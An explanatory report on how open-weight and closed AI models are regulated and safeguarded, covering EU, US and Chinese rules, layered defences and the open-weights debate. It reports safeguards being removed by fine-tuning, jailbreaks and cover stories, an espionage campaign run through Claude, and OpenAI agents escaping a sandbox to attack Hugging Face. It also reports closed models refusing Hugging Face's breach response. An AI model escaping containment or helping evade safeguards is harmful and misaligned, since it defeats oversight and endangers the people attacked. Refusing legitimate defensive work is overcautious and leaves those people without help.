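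The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to its capability. DeepSeek reported training V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet R1 was close to the best models of early 2025. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first, and people may have downloaded it by then. The Commission must also update the threshold when technology changes.

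According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the Commission had to decide when doing so makes someone responsible for a new model. The test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To apply it in practice, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

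Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning takes about as much computing power per token as the original training, so a company would have to fine-tune the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. The bank in the earlier example would need only a tiny fraction of that to teach its agent about mortgages, so it would remain a deployer.

Most people who remove safeguards would also fall below the one-third threshold. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the attack that filtered models resisted for longest used about 300 million tokens, roughly one 17,000th of the amount in this example. The rule works well to spare small businesses paperwork, but it does not cover the low-compute modifications that most worry safety researchers. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a dangerous modification that used less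 compute as a new model. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Anyone who modifies a model enough to take on legal duties usually has to document only their own changes and the data they added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, they take on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

### The Code of Practice after publication

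The Act does not specify how to test a model or how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives providers of systemic-risk models one way to fill these gaps. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that signs the chapter must confirm a written safety framework at least two weeks before launch and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Before release, it must also submit a report on the model's risks, its safeguards and any outside testing. Unlike most of the companies' own frameworks, the Code requires measurable risk tiers. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

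| What the Code asks | Closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a safety margin when judging risk | The developer can revise its judgement and its safeguards later | The margin has to cover changes that other people may make to the model |
| Monitor the model after release | The developer has usage records as well as outside reports | The developer has outside reports but no records from private copies |
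| Give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards | The developer has to arrange it | The download provides most of it |
| Protect the weights against theft | Until the developer retires the model | No longer required |
| Act if the risk becomes unacceptable | The developer can restrict or withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own files and warn people, but cannot recall copies |

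An open-weight developer therefore has less to do after release in two rows of the table, and cannot fully comply with the Code in two others. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code acknowledges how hard monitoring is in this case and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. This adjustment is sensible, but it leaves little room to correct a wrong judgement after release.

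Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The first published list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies that have not signed still have the same legal duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells them to report how they intend to comply.

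### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the duties applied to that model from the start. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million.

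The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, says the office was much more cooperative before August. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the provider has broken the law.

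Staffing limits how much the office can do. In July it had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. An adviser at SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

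The Digital Omnibus postponed the impact assessments that some deployers must carry out but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. It also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

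This ban takes some account of how much control a provider has. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in an introductory passage that precautions should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". If people do get round them, the provider has to respond in ways that are reasonable for the type of release, with open source given as an example. A company that runs an image generator on its own website could be expected to track misuse, whereas a developer that published the weights could not monitor the published version, though it could train a better one. The original developer might therefore not be in breach if somebody retrains a downloaded model to make abuse images, but using the system for that purpose is itself banned.

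### The United States

No federal statute sets safety duties specifically for frontier models, so the main American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer must publish basic information about such a model, including its intended uses and any restrictions, before or when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

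SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both an API and a download. It has no exemption for open weights, but it allows for developers who publish them by requiring the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights only. A start-up with $100 million in revenue has lighter duties whether its model is open or closed.

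New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, also has no exemption for open weights. It applies to large developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose and follow their own plans, so a developer could publish the weights of a fairly dangerous model without breaking either law, as long as it described the risk honestly and followed its plans.

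Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

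Approval before release would matter most for open weights, because a regulator could still restrict a closed model afterwards. Liability is harder to apply. If an agent built on an open-weight model attacked a hospital's network after three companies had modified it, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was responsible. A narrow liability rule would leave the victim without compensation from the developer, but a broad one might lead developers to stop publishing weights.

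### Export controls

Export rules can treat open and closed models differently. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. The department announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was also an export control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could receive the models, even inside the United States. No weights left Anthropic's servers, so the department was treating the use of a hosted model as an export. A similar order covering an open-weight model would have little effect on people who had already downloaded the weights.

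China's draft controls take nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

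The exemption seems to protect models that developers have already published. A company about to publish a restricted model for the first time might still need one of the simplified licences, which would give the government a chance to stop the release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

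Openness matters less inside China. Özcan and colleagues note that the country's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules cover services offered to the public, so they affect whoever runs a chatbot more than someone who only publishes weights.

### The argument over exemptions

Supporters of exemptions argue that open projects often lack lawyers and compliance staff. A volunteer group that gives away a small model earns nothing from it, and might stop publishing if it had to maintain two sets of documentation and pay a representative in Brussels. Users can also examine an open-weight model in ways that documentation for a closed model would not allow.

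This argument is good for small models but less convincing for large companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, publish weights but ranked low for transparency in 2025. Deployers that download a model without a contract, such as the bank, may also need documentation more than API customers do. The EU's requirement to publish instructions for use helps, but the instructions may not include the test results the bank needs.

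Critics add that publishing a model's weights does not make it less capable. Özcan and colleagues accept that no catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had occurred by July 2025, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. In the critics' view, a legal exemption for open models rewards developers for choosing the type of release that nobody can reverse.

The EU's compromise addresses much of this criticism, since it exempts open-source developers only from paperwork and denies even that exemption to the most capable models. It is weakest for models just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek V3, whose developer can afford to comply but may not have to. Supporters of openness also object that equal duties can be harder on open-weight developers, who have to anticipate problems that closed developers can fix as they arise. However, this difference comes mostly from the release itself,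 and a law that ignored it would require less of open-weight developers even though their mistakes last longer.

### Whom the law can reach

Suppose a regulator discovers that an open-weight model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. A million people use it through ten hosting companies, and 20,000 run it on their own machines. The regulator could get the ten companies to add filters or remove the model, which would cover 98 per cent of users. But the remaining 2 per cent would probably include the people most determined to misuse it.

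A regulator can have considerable influence over the use of a large model such as Kimi K3 through its hosts, but much less influence this way over a small one such as the compressed Inkling-Small. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

The regulator also needs the legal power to act against these companies. Because the EU treats the uploader as the provider, the AI Office cannot fine a sharing site for a developer's missing documentation. If the developer is abroad and exempt from appointing a representative, the office may not have anyone in Europe to contact.

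The Commission's guidelines partly deal with this for products. If a foreign developer clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider. It must then document a model it did not train, which gives it a good reason to choose another one. The rule works because the company has customers and assets in Europe. It does not work against criminals who download the model, because they have neither and are already breaking the law.

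## How well do the measures work together?

Regulators can enforce rules on hosting companies more easily than on people who run their own copies of a model, and every technical safeguard also has gaps. Developers therefore combine several measures so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm, an approach known as defence in depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* compares the measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up.

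### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts on a hosted model with four layers of protection. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration. The third column assumes that each layer stops the same share of whatever reaches it. The last column assumes that 5 per cent of attempts use a method that gets past all of the first three layers.

| Layer | Share it normally stops | Attempts left if every attempt faces all four layers | Attempts left if 5% beat the first three |
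|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90% | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Input filter | 80% | 200 | 690 |
| Output filter | 80% | 40 | 538 |
| Account monitoring | 50% | 20 | 269 |

In the third column, four imperfect layers together stop 99.8 per cent of attempts. In the last column, more than 13 times as many attempts succeed, and 250 of the 269 successful attempts use the special method.

This also changes which improvements are worth making. If the developer improved the input filter so that it stopped 90 per cent instead of 80, successes would fall from 20 to 10 in the first case, but only from 269 to about 260 in the second. Improving account monitoring from 50 to 75 per cent would cut the 269 to about 135. A developer therefore gains most from a layer that works differently from the others, and has to test the layers together to find out which share a weakness.

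A believable cover story can be one such shared weakness. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser in an offline test and told it this was a security exercise. No provider's safeguards intervened, including those of the model's developer, Z.ai, although the researchers' actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

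The calculation treats all attempts as equally harmful and ignores people who try again. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the harmless requests that each extra layer blocks.

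If somebody downloads the same model, the filters and account monitoring no longer apply. Refusals alone let 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts through. If the person then removes the refusals by fine-tuning, all 10,000 get through, and the only remaining limit is what the model can do.

In practice, refusals may be much less than 90 per cent effective. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can check the result for that model.

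Safety layers can also fail together inside a company, as containment and monitoring did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

### Replacing the missing layers

The developer of an open-weight model can't restore the safeguards that are lost after download, but other measures can partly replace them. AISI's researchers rate two techniques as especially important: careful selection of training data and full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model as an attacker would. They describe these ratings as best guesses. An audit can lead a developer to withhold a model that would have enabled attacks, though it doesn't block attacks itself.

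| What disappears after download | What can partly replace it | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, if somebody tampers with the model | Filtered training data | The developer, before release | An attacker can supply the missing text or retrain the model |
| The power to withdraw the model | Stricter tests and a wider safety margin | The developer, before release | Tests can miss abilities that people discover later |
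| The developer's filters | Filters and limits on what an agent can do | Hosts and deployers | Attackers who run their own copies can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | Checks on things an attacker needs besides the model, such as made-to-order DNA | Suppliers | An attacker can look for a careless supplier |
| Quick fixes to the service | Faster repair of the software that attackers target | Software makers and users | Some users install fixes late or never |

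To continue the example, suppose attackers have removed the model's refusals and all 10,000 attempts get an answer. If filtering the training data makes 95 per cent of the answers useless, 500 useful ones remain. If each of these leads to a plan that requires made-to-order DNA, and suppliers stop 80 per cent of the orders, 100 plans can continue.

That is fewer than the 269 successes against the hosted model, but only because of the percentages chosen. How well the measures work together also depends on the danger. Screening DNA orders does nothing to prevent an attack on a hospital's computers, and filtering works less well against hacking skills.

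### How ready are the measures outside AI?

Measures outside AI work whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none at all. Bengio and colleagues include them under societal resilience, a society's ability to resist harm, keep working during it, recover and adapt. Against a cyberattack, these measures could include requiring a second proof of identity at login, isolating infected machines and restoring data from offline backups. Against a biological attack, they could include screening DNA orders, detecting an outbreak early and stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics.

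In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described such efforts as uneven and largely untested against AI-related harm. Plans for responding to cyber incidents were fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content were still at an early stage. Many of the measures have been used for a long time, but against attackers who didn't have capable AI.

Ament and colleagues more recently tested one such measure, software patching. When a company repairs an open-source program, the repaired code often becomes public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw and exploit it during this interval, known as the patch gap.

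The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was available when each version of Firefox came out. It successfully attacked all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each. Anyone who visited the model's web page with one of these versions would have exposed files on their computer, even without clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the researchers allowed up to 48.

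Suppose a fix becomes public seven days before users get it. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit then has five days to use it. If the software maker shortens the gap to three days, the attacker has only one day. But if a better AI model can write the exploit in 12 hours, the attacker has two and a half days. Firefox and Chrome both ship weekly updates, which the researchers think may be too slow.

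The result has limits. Preparing the Firefox tests cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after roughly the same spending. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's maker fixed after the researchers reported it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. The experiment shows that patching can be too slow to stop a cheap attack made with a downloaded model. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

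Patching came under pressure on a much larger scale during "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws disclosed that month. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were strained. He thinks this looks like the system working, because more people and money were going into repairs. It could also mean that defenders had little capacity left for a second wave.

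There is less evidence about DNA screening. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If companies with 95 per cent of the market screened orders well, an attacker would look for one of the others, so the least careful supplier matters more than the average one. In Transformer, Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

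Funding is part of the difficulty, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for it. AISI awarded grants for safeguarding societal systems that could total £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers.

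### How open and closed models affect each other

A closed model's safeguards protect less once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. In the first example, the hosted model's four layers blocked 9,980 attempts. If people repeated only a tenth of these on a downloaded model that was just as capable and didn't refuse, they would get 998 answers, about 50 times the 20 that got past the hosted model's safeguards. Improving the host's filters further would hardly change the total number of answers people get.

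The safeguards on the best closed models therefore matter most during the months before open-weight models catch up, and how long that takes depends on the skill. In the joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

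Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. In Z.ai's own tests, it slightly outscored Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, with 54.4 per cent against 78.0. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A closed model's safeguards can thus lose much of their value against one kind of misuse, such as finding flaws, but still matter for another, such as exploiting them.

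Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, since they can experiment on their own copy without a host noticing. Account monitoring might then miss the few attempts they would need to make on the hosted service.

Closed developers benefit from open models too. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers of each type adopt the other's safety techniques. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of shared tools. Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google published for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, lets researchers study the patterns inside them. PAPILLON uses an open model on the user's own machine to remove private details from a question before sending it to a closed model. Conversely, a developer can check an open model's output with Mistral's closed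 moderation service.

The attack on Hugging Face showed how one type of model can help when the other does not. The company turned to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after closed models refused to help because of their restrictions on cybersecurity. Accounts differ on how much the open model mattered. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with the open model, while Axios describes the company as using it to investigate the breach. Trusted-access schemes could have avoided the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had joined one before the attack began.

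### Misuse on record

The clearest evidence of large-scale misuse of open-weight models is the child sexual abuse material that offenders make with modified image generators. Offenders can run these generators on their own machines, where no filter or account review can stop them. The evidence of misuse is weaker for text models. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release, according to Transformer, but that count doesn't show how many people used them to cause harm.

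The best evidence on closed models concerns cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that companies found, in their own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers split the attacks into harmless-looking steps and claimed to work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts, but its safeguards had not prevented the first break-ins.

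Anthropic could reconstruct the attack because the hackers' requests had passed through its servers. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, investigators might have found the stolen data without learning which model they had used. Records of misuse are therefore biased towards hosted services. Suppose 100 criminal groups use hosted models and 100 use downloaded ones. If hosts catch 40 of the first group and police discover 5 of the second, misuse of hosted models will look eight times as common in public records.

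This bias affects abuse images less because investigators can find the images themselves, whereas malicious code may carry no sign of the model that wrote it. Companies that host models also choose which cases to publish. So the record shows that people misuse both types of model, but not which type they misuse more.

The same bias makes a quiet period hard to interpret. In early October 2026, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and that little public evidence of new harm had appeared more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. He suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. After the wave of disclosures later that month, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" understated how expensive and difficult the period was for the software industry. Counting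 disclosed flaws doesn't resolve the question either, because the count rises when defenders use AI to find flaws as well as when attackers do.

### Withholding weights above a threshold

Supporters of a threshold accept that most models can be open, but they want developers to withhold the weights of models that could seriously help with, for example, a biological attack. Their main argument is that a developer can correct the mistake of withholding a safe model by publishing the weights later, but cannot recall a dangerous model once it is published, and the measures outside AI may not be ready.

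This argument is strongest in biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and it comes too late for people who have already caught the disease. A society that relied on outside measures might need years to prepare before it could safely tolerate such a model.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them. It reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows how readily an altered model can answer a dangerous request, although the answer may be wrong or add nothing to what a library contains. The article also argues that safeguards on open models are useful even though people can remove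 them, since people can sometimes remove those on closed models too.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. A country can forbid its own developers to publish a model, but a developer elsewhere may publish a similar one, so withholding a model may mostly delay the release of others like it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 a comparable open-weight model. Supporters of withholding can reply that the delay gave defenders a head start. A threshold for withholding models could also leave the most powerful ones with a few companies and the governments that oversee them.

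### Openness as a source of safety

Supporters of openness don't regard a closed model as a safe default. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and quotes their argument that closed models can be breached, misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks before the letter was published, later signed it.

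Another argument for openness is that it helps a larger and more varied group of defenders. Determined attackers may get a capable model by stealing an account, finding a jailbreak or waiting for another developer to publish one. Restrictions then fall most heavily on people who follow the rules, including small security teams and volunteers who maintain widely used software. With open weights, these defenders can inspect a model, adapt it and run it during an emergency without asking permission. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance in July to build open tools for cyber defence, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

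François and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of more than 45 experts, add that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets communities set safeguards that suit their own languages and cultures. They cite officials at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, who wrote that security specialists generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes what open models already make possible, including speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a tool that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone.

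Some supporters want even the most capable models to be open by default. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for this, alongside efforts to manage risks that are still uncertain. If developers open only older models, independent researchers can't study new dangers when they first appear.

The comparison with security tools is convincing for software, where defenders can use the same tool to find and repair a flaw, but less so for biology, where knowing how an attack works doesn't quickly protect anyone. François and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the open ecosystem, including a shortage of safety tests for many languages and limited defences against prompt injection in agents.

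### Deciding case by case

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei opposed a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, but said tests should be used to determine whether an open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce that risk.

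This approach has the advantage of treating different dangers differently. A model might be safe to publish despite strong hacking skills if software makers can patch quickly, while another with lower overall scores might be too dangerous because of its knowledge of viruses. A developer could also earn permission for a more open release by improving its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues similarly want release standards, built-in safeguards and societal preparedness to reinforce one another. A model once considered too dangerous could become acceptable as DNA screening or patching improved.

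Current tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. The case-by-case approach also needs somebody with the authority to stop a release, and in many countries nobody has it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it too would suffer from them. If a model fails the tests and no safeguard can fix the problem, the developer must withhold the weights, as it would under a threshold. The two approaches then differ mainly in how much proof a developer must provide before it publishes the weights.

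Commercial interests explain only part of this debate. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and computing that people use to run open ones. But OpenAI and Google also earn money from closed models, and they signed the letter supporting open weights.

### The factual disputes

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk people may impose on others and how much power a few companies should have. The sides also disagree about what will happen, and better evidence could narrow that disagreement.

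| Question | Supporters of withholding tend to expect | Supporters of openness tend to expect | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does access help attackers or defenders more? | Attackers, especially in biology | Defenders, who can inspect and adapt the model | The time needed to attack and to repair, measured separately for each field |
| How much does one more open model add? | A lot, if it is the first without enforceable safeguards | Little, if attackers can already get similar help | Trials that compare it with the best help attackers can get now, including from closed models |
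| Will built-in safeguards last? | No, because tampering is cheap | Long enough to deter many people, with better methods to come | Attacks by independent teams with realistic money and data |
| Can outside measures keep up? | Not soon enough for the worst dangers | Yes, if defenders have good models too | Records of patching times, and secret test orders sent to DNA suppliers |
| Can restrictions hold? | Long enough to be useful | Not for long, because somebody else will publish | How soon open models match those that developers withhold |

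Supporters of a case-by-case approach can accept either answer to most of these questions, but their approach depends on tests that can show which answer is right for a particular model.

Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur. Such predictions make it harder for either side to reinterpret events afterwards. But to check any that concern the type of model, investigators would have to identify the attackers' model, which is hardest when the attackers ran it on their own machines.
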